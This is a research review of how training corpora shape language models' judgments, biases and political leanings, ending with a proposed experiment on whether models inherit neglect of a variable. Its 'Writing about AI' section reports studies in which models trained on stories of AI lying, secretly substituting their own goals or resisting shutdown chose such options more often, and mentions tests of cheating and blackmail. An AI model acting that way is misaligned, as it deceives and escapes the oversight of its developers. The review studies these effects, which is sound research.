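Models can underestimate the probability that hypotheses are true when judging evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 estimated the probability of biological hypotheses, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells. They were given up to 16 results from related experiments but none from the experiment that tested the hypothesis. Half the hypotheses were true, but the models' probabilities were too low on average, whereas we would expect an inherited bias towards positive results to make them too high.

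The low probabilities may reflect sound knowledge. Most drugs presumably don't affect most genes, so someone who didn't know that the researchers had balanced the test between true and false hypotheses would be right to start with a low estimate. Telling the models to start from 50% made their probabilities somewhat more accurate but made them worse at distinguishing true hypotheses from false ones.

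Igoe and colleagues also measured how each new result changed the models' estimates. Supporting results raised the estimates, contrary results lowered them, and inconclusive ones had little effect, so the models were not treating every experiment as a success. However, they generally changed their estimates by more than the results justified. They also gave too much weight to summaries of a drug's effect on all genes, which had little bearing on the gene in question.

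In *Comparing Observational Exposure-Phenotype Correlations With Large Language Model Predictions*, Patel, Manrai and colleagues tested what an OpenAI model remembered about 1,500 pairs of an exposure, such as a chemical or a food, and a bodily trait. In survey data from 80,000 American adults, a third of the pairs had a link that passed a strict statistical test, a third passed only a looser one, and a third passed neither. The model, told to act as an epidemiologist, rated the evidence "high" for only 23 pairs, "trending" for 244 and "borderline" for 1,233.

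So the model was cautious, perhaps excessively, given that 500 of the links had passed the strict test. Its confidence was informative: it correctly predicted the direction of the link for 73% of the pairs it rated highest, but for only 12% of those it called borderline. However, 41% of the references it gave in support could not be verified. The model was also instructed to grade the evidence, which encourages caution, so a user who simply asked whether a chemical affects a trait might have received a more confident answer.

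### Summaries that claim more than the paper

Suppose a trial found that a drug reduced pain in 40 young men, and a summary says that the drug reduces pain. The summary seems to apply to women and older people too, even though it doesn't contradict the paper. Chauhan, Peters and Chin-Yee found in 2025 that models' summaries overgeneralised in this way in 26 to 73% of cases, and that models were nearly five times as likely as human summarisers to broaden a paper's claims.

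Brevity can't fully explain this, since people who summarise papers also have to leave things out. Models may have learned from press releases and abstracts that state findings without their limits. Raters may also have preferred short, confident answers during post-training. When told to keep the content of the abstracts it polished, a model preserved statements that are easy to lose, which suggests that the instruction matters too. But polishing is easier than summarising, and counting null statements would not detect a missing qualifier such as "in young men".

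A paper's wording may also influence how models judge it. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two open models score 73,489 articles from 15 journals in the health and life sciences against the criteria of the UK's national research assessment. The table shows how often some words appeared in the titles and abstracts of articles that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored above and below the median.

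| Word | Higher-scoring half | Lower-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| we | 55.5% | 39.1% |
| here | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| novel | 12.0% | 6.1% |
| virus | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| patients | 24.1% | 30.7% |
| questionnaire | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| students | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The strongest pattern was in style. Abstracts that used "we", sometimes in phrases like "here we show", scored higher than those that used headings such as "objectives" and "methods". The model may give higher scores to abstracts that sound confident. But headings are common in clinical papers, which also scored lower for their subject matter, so these figures don't separate the effect of style from that of topic. Scoring the same abstracts written in both styles would isolate the effect of style.

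### Favoured topics and famous papers

The table also shows that GPT-OSS-120B gave higher scores to articles on viruses, genes and cells than to surveys and studies of patients or students. On the four-point scale, abstracts averaged 2.69 in the journal *Viruses* and 2.21 in the medical journal *Medicina*. Thelwall cautions that the virus papers may simply be better.

Human experts have similar preferences. Thelwall cites an earlier analysis of 122,331 articles in the British assessment. Experts tended to give higher scores to papers written in the first person, and seemed to give lower scores to research on education or with qualitative methods. A model could have picked up these preferences from what scientists write about each other's work. It could also have judged the papers correctly, or shared a prejudice with the experts. We can't tell which from the scores without an independent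 measure of quality.

Comparing two models avoids part of this problem. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave relatively higher scores to research using machine learning than GPT-OSS-120B did. Since both scored the same articles, at least one of them must be biased, whatever the articles' true quality. Each model also favoured different articles when it read the full text instead of the abstract, so what a user pastes into the prompt can change which topics score well. Neither comparison shows whether the bias comes from pretraining or post-training.

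Thelwall describes a 2025 study in which models tended to give higher scores to articles with more citations, from higher-impact journals and by authors in large Western countries, although this varied between fields. The models read only titles and abstracts, so they must have responded to the topic or the writing, or remembered the article from training. Much-cited articles may also be better on average, so the higher scores at most suggest a bias.

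Famous papers have a further advantage when a model suggests what to read. Bao and colleagues cite 2026 research by Algaba and colleagues as showing that AI literature search tools make highly cited work even more prominent. One simple explanation is that models better recall material mentioned often in their training data, as Smith and colleagues found in a test of scholarly references. A model that suggests only papers it can recall correctly will favour famous ones even if nobody has trained it to prefer them. Letting the model search a database could remove that limit, but ranking the results by citations would bring the preference back.

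Some of the narrowing comes from the people who use these systems. Bao and colleagues found that hypotheses from reasoning models were about as varied as those from human authors. But when 5,259 scientists rated models' hypotheses about their own papers, they were more willing to pursue the ones that resembled their own ideas and gave more weight to plausibility than to novelty.

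## The same model trained on different texts: partisan news, old archives and writing about AI

GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 gave high scores to different research, but they differ in size, design and post-training as well as in their training texts, so any of these could explain the difference in scores. Researchers can isolate the effect of the texts by training copies of one model on different corpora and keeping everything else the same. Even a flawed questionnaire is then useful, because if its wording makes models more likely to agree with its statements, it should affect all the copies, and a difference between them must have another source.

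The experiments with two chemistry training sets and with medical and general corpora used this approach, which has its own weaknesses. Training involves chance, so two copies trained on identical texts would still differ a little, and many researchers can afford to train only one copy per corpus. Corpora also tend to differ in several ways. A political forum has slang, jokes and short posts as well as a political leaning, and researchers cannot tell from a matched experiment which of these changed the model.

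Inheritance also has to be defined more loosely for partisan news, old books and stories about AI. Nobody can measure whether taxes ought to rise, for example, so there is no ground truth to compare the texts with. These experiments mostly show whether a model's output becomes more like the texts it was trained on.

### Partisan news and forums

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of two 2019 models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora of similar size. Three contained news from outlets that the website AllSides rates as left, centre or right. The other three came from left-leaning, right-leaning and non-political Reddit forums, with the non-political forums serving as the centre. The researchers used a classifier to remove potentially hateful posts, both to avoid creating hateful models and to test whether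 text that is not openly hateful could still make a model unfair.

They then gave each model the political compass test, a list of 62 statements to agree or disagree with, including one that mothers' first duty is to be homemakers. The answers produce a social score from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative) and an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right). RoBERTa can only fill in blanks, so Feng and colleagues had it complete "I … with this statement" and compared the probabilities it gave to words like "agree" and words like "oppose". GPT-2 wrote replies, and another program classified whether they agreed with the statement.

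Left-leaning and right-leaning texts generally moved the models in the direction of their own leaning. In the most striking case, RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on the left-leaning forums. Most changes were much smaller. RoBERTa's social score moved by an average of 1.60 points with Reddit and 0.64 with news, and its economic score by 0.90 and 0.61. A six-point shift on one of three Reddit corpora would by itself make the average social shift at least two points, so these averages presumably let opposite shifts cancel or include further runs. Models of different sizes from the same family also scored noticeably differently on the test, so a shift of less than a point is hard to interpret.

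Training for longer and on more partisan text did not push RoBERTa to the extremes. When Feng and colleagues split the corpora at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, models trained on the later texts usually ended up further from the centre than those trained on the earlier ones. One exception was the model trained on right-leaning forums, which moved left on economics. The researchers suggest it had picked up anti-establishment feeling, but this is a guess made after seeing the result.

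The practical effects were smaller. The researchers trained the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions on the same labelled examples to detect hate speech and false political claims. On one of two hate speech datasets, the original was right 88.7% of the time (averaged over hateful and harmless texts), and the partisan versions ranged from 88.3% to 88.8%. On false claims, the original scored 88.8%, the left-news version 88.6% and the right-forum version 86.0%.

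The differences were clearer for particular targets of hate speech:

| Target | Left news | Left forums | Right news | Right forums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |
| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |

The left-leaning versions were one or two points better at detecting attacks on Black and LGBTQ+ people. Feng and colleagues say the right-leaning versions did better for dominant groups such as men and white people. That pattern is less consistent, since the right-forum version was the best for white people but the worst for men. Each side's models tended to be stricter about false claims from the other side's news outlets.

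Feng and colleagues also combined the partisan models, which raised accuracy on false claims to 90.9%. They attribute the improvement to the variety of perspectives. However, combining several models often improves accuracy even when the models share the same politics, and the published results compare the combination only with single models.

### How political ordinary corpora are

RoBERTa and GPT-2 are now outdated, and developers of general models don't normally finish training on one side's news. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the political content of newer open models' training data. They sampled between 175,000 and 474,000 documents from each of four pretraining corpora, and more from two sets used to post-train OLMo 3. They then used language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning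 or neutral.

About 5.4% of the pretraining documents and 2.5% of the post-training documents had a political leaning. There were 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in pretraining, and 4.5 to 6.3 in post-training. The true ratios may be higher, because in a test on news articles the classifier identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. However, nearly all the documents are neutral, so even a low false positive rate could distort the ratios in either direction.

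Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions in the texts with those of the models. They had GPT-5.4 mini label the documents as supporting or opposing eight policies, such as stricter migration rules or a larger welfare state. The models responded to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, 2,160 times per statement, with many different wordings. On average, a model's positions on the eight policies correlated at 0.88 with those in its training texts. The correlation was 0.92 for the OLMo 3 base model and its main corpus. For Pythia it was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because Pythia gave many invalid answers.

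The high correlation between the models and their pretraining corpora shows that models and web text lean the same way on these policies, but not that each model follows its particular corpus. The positions in the four corpora had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model would match a corpus it had never seen almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say that the model-corpus correlation does not establish cause.

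The partisan experiment provides causal evidence, though it used older models and texts with much more concentrated politics. It makes inheritance the most likely explanation for at least part of the correlation. In OLMo 3, post-training seems to have added little to the correlation, which rose only from 0.91 to 0.96 after the first stage, even though the post-training texts were more one-sided.

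### Models trained only on old texts

Old archives offer a bigger contrast than two sides of today's politics. A current model asked to speak as someone from 1910 has already been trained on accounts of the rest of the century. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* compares the model to a historian studying the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget what came next. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, 2025) found that a current model given examples of period prose still did not write in a consistent period style, and tentatively concluded that pretraining on period texts may be necessary.

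Several groups have trained language models on old texts. A team of economic historians made the Ranke-4B models, which have 4 billion parameters and were trained on 80 billion tokens, with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931.

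Tests confirm that these models give little correct information about events after their cut-off dates. Luo and colleagues asked several of them about 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Talkie gave the right year and some further correct information for 34.5% of the events before its cut-off and for none after it. TypewriterLM did so for 6.2% before and 0.1% after. This is a clear case of models inheriting a gap from their training texts, but almost none of those texts mention the later events, whereas at least a few usually mention a neglected variable.

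The filtering was imperfect. Some library catalogues date a journal by its first issue, so later volumes got into TypewriterLM's corpus, and the model learned about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Talkie learned some details of the Second World War. Luo and colleagues warn that modern social values could have leaked in too, and would be much harder to detect than a date.

The models also reflect the style of their texts. Luo and colleagues used a current model to rewrite some questions from a common test of everyday reasoning in older prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66% to 54%. A researcher who asks a model trained on old texts questions in modern wording may therefore mistake the effect of unfamiliar wording for a difference in knowledge or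 opinion.

There is much less evidence about values. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects the culture and values of its texts and can offend users. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) states that its model of classical Chinese reproduces the sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. Such warnings are probably right, but they are not measurements of the models' values.

*Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books* (2025) trained existing models further, each on books from a single decade, and measured how their associations changed. The share of answers that portrayed mathematicians as Black fell from 28% in the 1950s version to 6% in the 2010s version. The share that linked Islam with defacing a monument rose from 22% to 48%, with a sharp increase in the 2000s.

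Newer texts did not always make the models less prejudiced. The paper links the changes to earlier research on the scarcity of Black scientists in recent literature and on stereotypes of Muslims after the attacks of September 2001. To tell whether the models copied the books' associations or exaggerated them, one would need to count those associations in the books and compare the counts with these shares.

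Levine and colleagues came close to a matched comparison by training a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and amount of computation, on web text. Talkie scored lower than the twin on knowledge questions, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on tasks involving language understanding and numbers.

The twins also differ in the quality of their texts, because old books have to be scanned and the scans contain errors. In a separate experiment, models trained on ordinary scans learned 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Levine and colleagues compared the twins' abilities but did not report a comparison of their opinions.

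Post-training can also add modern influences to a model trained on old texts. Talkie learned to hold conversations partly from ratings by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and an earlier version answered in lists after this training, like a modern web article. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM, limiting each response in its post-training data to words from a historical source passage, plus a few function words such as "the".

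In *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), 240 people tried to predict how either talkie or GPT-5.5 would judge morally contested situations. Those who predicted talkie's judgments became less inclined to believe that people in the past were more moral. Talkie's answers were evidently different enough to change people's minds, but the experiment measured participants' beliefs, not how closely talkie's values match its texts. Yakura and colleagues also point out that no available model differs from talkie only in its cut-off date, and that talking to talkie does not establish what people in 1930 believed.

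### Writing about AI

The web contains many stories, news reports and research papers in which AI systems lie, seize power or resist being shut down. Researchers call such a system misaligned, meaning it acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. A model trained on these texts might learn that AI systems behave this way, and then do the same.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. One model trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most writing about AI, around 9% of the data, and replaced it with repeats of other documents. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as invented news reports, papers and film plots. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems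 misbehaving when the stakes were high, and the other's showed them behaving well. Further models received such documents only near the end of training.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, an AI system designing its successor can give it the developers' goals or secretly substitute its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks, and the researchers generated no documents for them. The table shows the percentage of the time that the models chose the bad option.

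| Training texts | Covered questions | Textbook questions | Covered questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31 | 22 | 31 |
| Misbehaviour added throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 |
| Misbehaviour added at the end | 74 | 68 | 46 |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 |
| Good behaviour added at the end | 1 | 1 | 15 |

Removing most writing about AI made the model choose the bad option less often, which supports the worry about ordinary web text. But guessing would score 50%, so the ordinary model's score of 45% does not show a strong tendency to misbehave. Small models also tend to prefer whichever option comes first. Because the researchers presented the options in both orders, this preference pulls scores towards 50%, and it was strongest in the ordinary model. But it probably explains little of the gap. Even picking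 the first option 60% of the time would raise a score of 45% by only one or two points.

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing text. The added documents explained why the AI system rejected the bad option, so they may have worked almost like instructions for the test. Stories about kind and loyal AI characters, usually in less dangerous situations, worked much less well. Still, the explanatory documents also helped on textbook questions they had not been written for, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

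The timing of the documents also mattered. Documents about misbehaviour added throughout training raised the rate by only 6 points on covered questions and not at all on textbook ones. Adding the same kind of document in the last stage raised the rates by 29 and 28 points, with less than a tenth as much text. This may be relevant to domain texts in general, because developers usually adapt a model to medicine or law at the end of training. Such a model could take on more of the field's habits than the field's small share of the training text would suggest.

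All the models then went through the same post-training, with about 2 million example conversations followed by pairs of better and worse answers. Among the four models that had the same texts throughout training, the spread in bad choices shrank from 42 points to 22. The model that read about misbehaviour throughout training even did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour can make it easier for post-training to remove. But the model that read about misbehaviour only at the end was still worse than the ordinary one after post-training.

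Training each model took about 20,000 hours of GPU time, so the researchers trained only one per condition, and the error bars cover only changes in the wording and order of the questions. A drop from 45% to 9% is very unlikely to be chance, but a difference of 6 points could be. Good behaviour on this test doesn't require the added documents. OLMo 3, whose post-training data Tice and colleagues borrowed, chose the bad option 15% of the time without them, though its pretraining was different and it had further post-training.

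### Whether the effect survives in stronger models

Before the experiment appeared in full, the AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* had argued that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's alignment compared with post-training. Its example was Claude 4, which mostly behaves like the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be rather than like an AI from science fiction. The smaller spread after post-training partly supports this argument, but the remaining spread of 22 points is too large to ignore. An early summary of *Alignment Pretraining* also reported that later training on harmless data made models drift back towards the rates they had before post-training.

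The best check so far comes from OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good behaviour, one on the same number about misbehaviour, and one on neither. They then trained all three to reason through mathematics and coding problems, without any safety training that could have hidden the effect.

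On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. The two versions trained on texts about AI behaviour differed clearly on only two of seven conversation tests. The version trained on texts about good behaviour did better on a test of blackmail, and the one trained on texts about misbehaviour did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, such as impossible coding problems that test whether it cheats, the three versions' averages did not differ significantly.

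Another unexpected result of the conversation tests was that both versions trained on the documents did at least as well as the version trained on neither set. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the subject of alignment more prominent for the model, regardless of how the AI systems in them behaved. It also notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that other kinds of documents might work better.

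Geodesic Research, the group behind the original experiment, has since written that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" for models that go through commercial post-training. It now works mainly with a 120-billion-parameter model and adds documents late in training. Young describes one such experiment, in which the documents portrayed AI systems that misbehave only in a mode marked by a new token. The model's misalignment stayed largely within that mode. This shows that descriptions of AI can influence a much larger model under some conditions, but not that ordinary science fiction does.

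### A change of opinion is different from neglect

The scales in these studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but the effects generally shrink as the test moves away from the training texts. Training on left-leaning forums moved RoBERTa 6 points out of a possible 20 on a questionnaire about political opinions, while training on partisan texts changed its detection of hate speech by only a point or two. Documents about well-behaved AI systems cut bad choices by 36 percentage points on questions about similar situations, but in OpenAI's model they made no consistent difference on realistic tasks. Questionnaire results can therefore overstate how much a corpus will affect ordinary use.

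Nearly all of these tests also measure which side the model takes on a named issue, so they can't detect a factor that the model would fail to raise. Suppose someone asks two partisan models why rents are rising, and one blames landlords while the other blames building regulations. If neither mentions interest rates, both may have learned from texts that neglect them. A matched comparison would miss this, because a gap that both corpora share produces no difference between the models.

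Ceron and colleagues did find that left-leaning documents more often discussed affordable housing, renewable energy and minority rights, while right-leaning ones paid more attention to taxation, gun laws and Christianity. These differences might affect which subjects a model raises unprompted, but the researchers compared only positions on policies.

Removing most writing about AI from one model's training texts was the closest thing here to an experiment on neglect. But each test question described a danger and offered a safe option, so the results do not show whether the model would consider human oversight if someone asked it to plan an automated factory. If OpenAI's suggestion about prominence is right, training on texts about a subject made the model take that subject into account more, even when the texts set a bad example.

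A prompt can partly make up for what a model's training text lacks. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few examples of computer programs, then asked for new ones. The models solved some very simple problems. For example, talkie turned a program that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus. It could use an idea from outside its corpus once someone had supplied it, but the result doesn't show whether it would have thought of programming by itself.

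Models trained on old texts could also be used to test what a model leaves out when the prompt doesn't ask for it. TypewriterLM's corpus consists almost entirely of books from Harvard's library, and talkie's texts also come from what people printed and libraries kept, so people who seldom appeared in print are probably scarce in both. Someone could ask talkie to invent a large number of ordinary people, then compare their sexes, occupations and homes with those recorded in censuses from the period.

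## How to test whether neglect of a variable transfers

A test for neglect, unlike the matched-model studies, needs corpora that describe the same events and differ only in how often they mention one of the causes. Real archives never differ in only this way, but researchers could write such corpora themselves. Nobody seems to have run the crop-yield experiment proposed below in this form, though researchers have already tried most of its parts.

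### An island with two causes

Imagine an island where farmers grow one crop, and only rainfall and soil acidity affect the harvest. Let R be 1 in a season of good rain and −1 in a poor one, and let A be 1 for mildly acid soil and −1 for severely acid soil. Each value is equally common, and the two are independent. The harvest, in sacks per field, is

Y = 50 + 10R + 10A + chance

A field yields about 70 sacks when rainfall and acidity are both good, 30 when both are bad and 50 otherwise. The researchers wrote the equation that produces these yields, so they know the two variables matter equally.

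A program draws 100,000 harvests from the equation and produces three sets of reports on them. All three sets give the same fields, rainfall and yields, but one mentions acidity in 10% of its reports, another in 50% and the third in 90%. Jia and colleagues changed which reactions a model learned from, whereas this test changes only how often the reports mention acidity. The reports that mention it have to be chosen at random, because if they were only the ones on bad harvests, the sets would also differ in what they implied about acidity's effect.

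Even the 10% corpus contains 10,000 reports that give the acidity, and in those reports, as in the 90% corpus, mild soil yields 20 sacks more than severe soil. An ideal predictor could therefore learn the full effect of acidity from any of the three corpora. But after training on the 10% corpus, it would still mention acidity in only a tenth of the reports it wrote.

Ordinary web text contains plenty of information about soil, so the researchers would train small models from scratch on the reports mixed with simple stories, and replace "rainfall" and "acidity" with made-up words. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) used a similar method in *LECAT*. They added invented facts, such as that "pezzdens" are fast, to one in every 100 samples of a corpus of children's stories, then trained a 68-million-parameter model on it.

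They varied how the text expressed the facts. After training on plain repetition, the model still linked pezzdens with speed in 90% of checks that added an irrelevant detail, but adding a detail that should have strengthened the link did so in only 3% of checks. After training on sentences that gave conditions for being fast or slow, the figures were 35% and 62%. The error bars show variation between points in training, not between repeated runs, but these gaps are large. The crop reports would therefore need equally varied wording at every mention rate. Otherwise, the corpus with a 90% mention rate might just repeat the same few sentences about acidity more often.

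### Mentions, weight and knowledge

To measure the mention rate, the researchers would repeatedly ask each model open-ended questions, such as why a certain harvest was poor or what a farmer should check before next season, and calculate the share of answers that mention acidity. They would sample answers in proportion to their probabilities, because always taking the most likely answer would amplify any bias.

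To measure the weight a model gives to acidity, the researchers would give it the acidity and the rainfall, change one at a time, and record how much the predicted harvest changes. If changing the acidity shifts the prediction by 12 sacks and changing the rainfall shifts it by 20, the weight of acidity is 12/(12 + 20), or about 0.38, compared with a true weight of 0.5.

Direct questions, such as whether acidity affects the harvest and by how much, test the model's knowledge. Some need to be about things that have no effect, because otherwise a model that answers yes to everything would look well informed.

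A variable can strongly affect a model's decisions even if the model's explanations never mention it. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it again chose the woman, in 70% of trials. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender. In a similar test, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) inserts a detail into a question, measures how much the prediction changes, and compares that change with whether the explanation mentions the detail.

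For a model that rarely mentions acidity, the other two results would narrow down the reason:

| Weight in predictions | Answers to direct questions | Likely reason for the silence |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.5 | correct | the model has learned the effect and uses it, but does not raise it |
| near 0 | correct | the model can state the effect but does not apply it |
| near 0 | wrong | the model has not learned the effect |

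### The transfer slope

The transfer slope is the change in the model's mention rate divided by the change in the corpus's:

slope = (m₂ − m₁)/(c₂ − c₁)

The slope is (m₂ − m₁)/(c₂ − c₁), where c₁ and c₂ are the mention rates of two corpora and m₁ and m₂ are the rates of the models trained on them. Suppose models trained on corpora with mention rates of 10%, 50% and 90% mention acidity in 4%, 52% and 97% of their explanations. The slope between the lowest and highest rates is (97 − 4)/(90 − 10), or about 1.16. It is 1.20 over the lower half and about 1.13 over the upper half. With 1,000 answers per model, sampling error would shift the overall slope by only about 0.02 either way, so differences between training runs would probably matter more.

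A slope of 0 means that the mention rate in the corpus has no effect on the model. A slope between 0 and 1 means that differences between corpora pass partly to the models, a slope of 1 means that they pass in full, and a slope above 1 means that the models enlarge them.

The slope measures only how the models' rates change with the corpus, so researchers also need to report the rates themselves. If a model mentions acidity in 5% of answers whichever corpus it was trained on, the slope is 0, but the model still neglects acidity, perhaps because post-training rewarded short answers. If models mention acidity in 0%, 40% and 80% of answers after training on texts that mention it 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, the slope is 1, but each model mentions acidity 10 points less often than its texts do.

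*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated marking of English learners' work, measures amplification more simply, by subtracting the disparity in the data from the disparity in the model's output. For the invented mention rates, this gives −6, +2 and +7 points. The measure works with a single corpus, but a gap of −6 points could have come from the texts, the training method or the question. Comparing several corpora makes it possible to tell which.

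Linguists have drawn the same distinction among human learners. *When Learners Surpass their Sources* (2014) says Elissa Newport and colleagues used "frequency matching" for learners who reproduce the rates in the speech they hear, and "frequency boosting" for those who exaggerate them. Boosting can be an improvement, since it leads some children to speak more consistently than their parents.

A straight line may fit the results badly. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of them when they made up 25% of the corpus or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. At 20%, it still learned almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. They attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which it uses where doing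 so most reduces the training loss. One rule about soil should take far less capacity than 320,000 biographies, but Gu and colleagues also found a jump for a single skill, calculating the slope of a line. The crop experiment should therefore include some corpora with mention rates well below 10%.

The corpus's mention rate also has to be measured in texts of the kind the question calls for. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) compared how often 13 models used certain stylistic features with how often those features appeared in a sample of the models' training text, or a substitute for it. On average, the models used headings about 169 times as often as the training text did, and semicolons 3% as often. Mahapatra attributes much of this difference to the prompts, which asked for explanations, while the corpora contained documents of every kind. Dividing a model's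 mention rate by the rate in a whole web corpus would also compare different kinds of text. This problem is smaller on the island, where every text about farming is a report.

### Controls, and a result that would refute inheritance

Reports that omit acidity should include another detail from a long list, so that all three corpora are the same length. It is easy to leave a small difference in length. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) cut a set of filtered corpora to the same number of lines, but one still had 4% fewer tokens than the full corpus.

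Each corpus also needs several models with different random seeds, which set the starting parameters. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) reports different results even from repeating exactly the same stretch of training, and attributes this to how the work is spread across processors. Five seeds is a sensible minimum. If the corpus made no difference, all five comparisons would point in the expected direction by luck one time in 32, or about 3%. With four seeds the figure is 6%, which misses the usual 5% threshold.

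Another set of corpora would vary how often the reports mention something with no effect, such as the colour of the farm gate. If the slope for gate colour is as steep as the slope for acidity, the models repeat whatever their texts mention. If it is flatter, what the models have learned about causes must also affect what they mention. Rainfall and acidity should swap roles in half the runs, in case one of the made-up words is easier to learn.

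The remaining controls concern the models and the questions:

- Ask every question in about ten wordings.
- Train models of at least two sizes, preferably tenfold apart.
- Test each model before and after the same post-training, using example conversations that never mention farming.
- Test each model with and without retrieval, searching the 10% corpus in some runs and the 90% corpus in others.

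The test needs 60 training runs (three corpora, two neglected variables, five seeds and two model sizes), plus those for gate colour. This is feasible with small models. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) say in *Under the Influence* that repeating all their experiments, with models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, would take about 730 hours of GPU time. Tice and colleagues needed far more for a single model.

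A slope near 0 would mean that models mention acidity about equally often whether a tenth or nine-tenths of their texts do. This would refute inheritance in this setting if the margin of error excluded slopes above about 0.1, both sizes gave similar results, and the models had clearly learned from the reports, as shown, for instance, by predicting harvests from rainfall.

Some versions of the test are very unlikely to produce such a result. Given the opening of a farm report, a model that hasn't been post-trained will continue it much as the reports do, so its slope should be near 1 simply because next-word training worked. The question about what a farmer should check next season is more informative, especially after post-training, because none of the reports answer it. A slope of 1 on that question before post-training and 0 afterwards would mean that the model inherited the neglect from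 the texts and post-training removed it.

### Taking texts out and putting them in

The most direct precedent is *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018), in which Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues removed documents from the training text and trained again. They studied word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words around it. Using 20 years of *New York Times* articles, they measured how much more closely the embeddings linked science with men and art with women than the reverse. They estimated how much each article contributed to this bias and removed the 10,000 that contributed most, less than 1% of the collection. In one common kind of embedding, the bias fell from 1.35 to 0.11.

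The estimates agreed closely with the results of retraining (r² was at least 0.985 in every set-up). Removing the chosen articles significantly changed the bias in 38 of 40 trials, compared with only 2 of 36 when articles were removed at random. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms. A researcher who deleted every report containing the word "acidity" could likewise miss some that affect what a model learns about acidic soil but call it "sour" instead.

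Nadkarni and colleagues applied the approach to the language model OLMo 2. They identified facts that the model had learned between two saved copies, then repeated that stretch of training after replacing the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. The model learned fewer facts, but its accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than always giving the most common answer would achieve. The learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either half, which made up 17 to 44% of the documents. Earlier training may have helped the model learn the facts that survived.

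Small edits to training text can also have large effects. *Pythia* (2023) describes repeating the last 7% of training from saved copies of the models, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. Everything else, including the order of the texts, stayed the same. On a test that links pronouns to occupations, the largest retrained model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite.

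Linguists have gone furthest in removing one thing from a corpus, because grammar is easy to search for. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) filtered out as little as 0.067% of the sentences in a 100-million-word corpus and checked a sample by hand to make sure the filter had worked. Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences with words like "anymore", which normally need a negative word nearby. Accuracy on such words fell from 86% to 54%, close to chance. When they removed the sentences that supported facts, accuracy on those facts fell by only 3 or 4 points, from about 20%.

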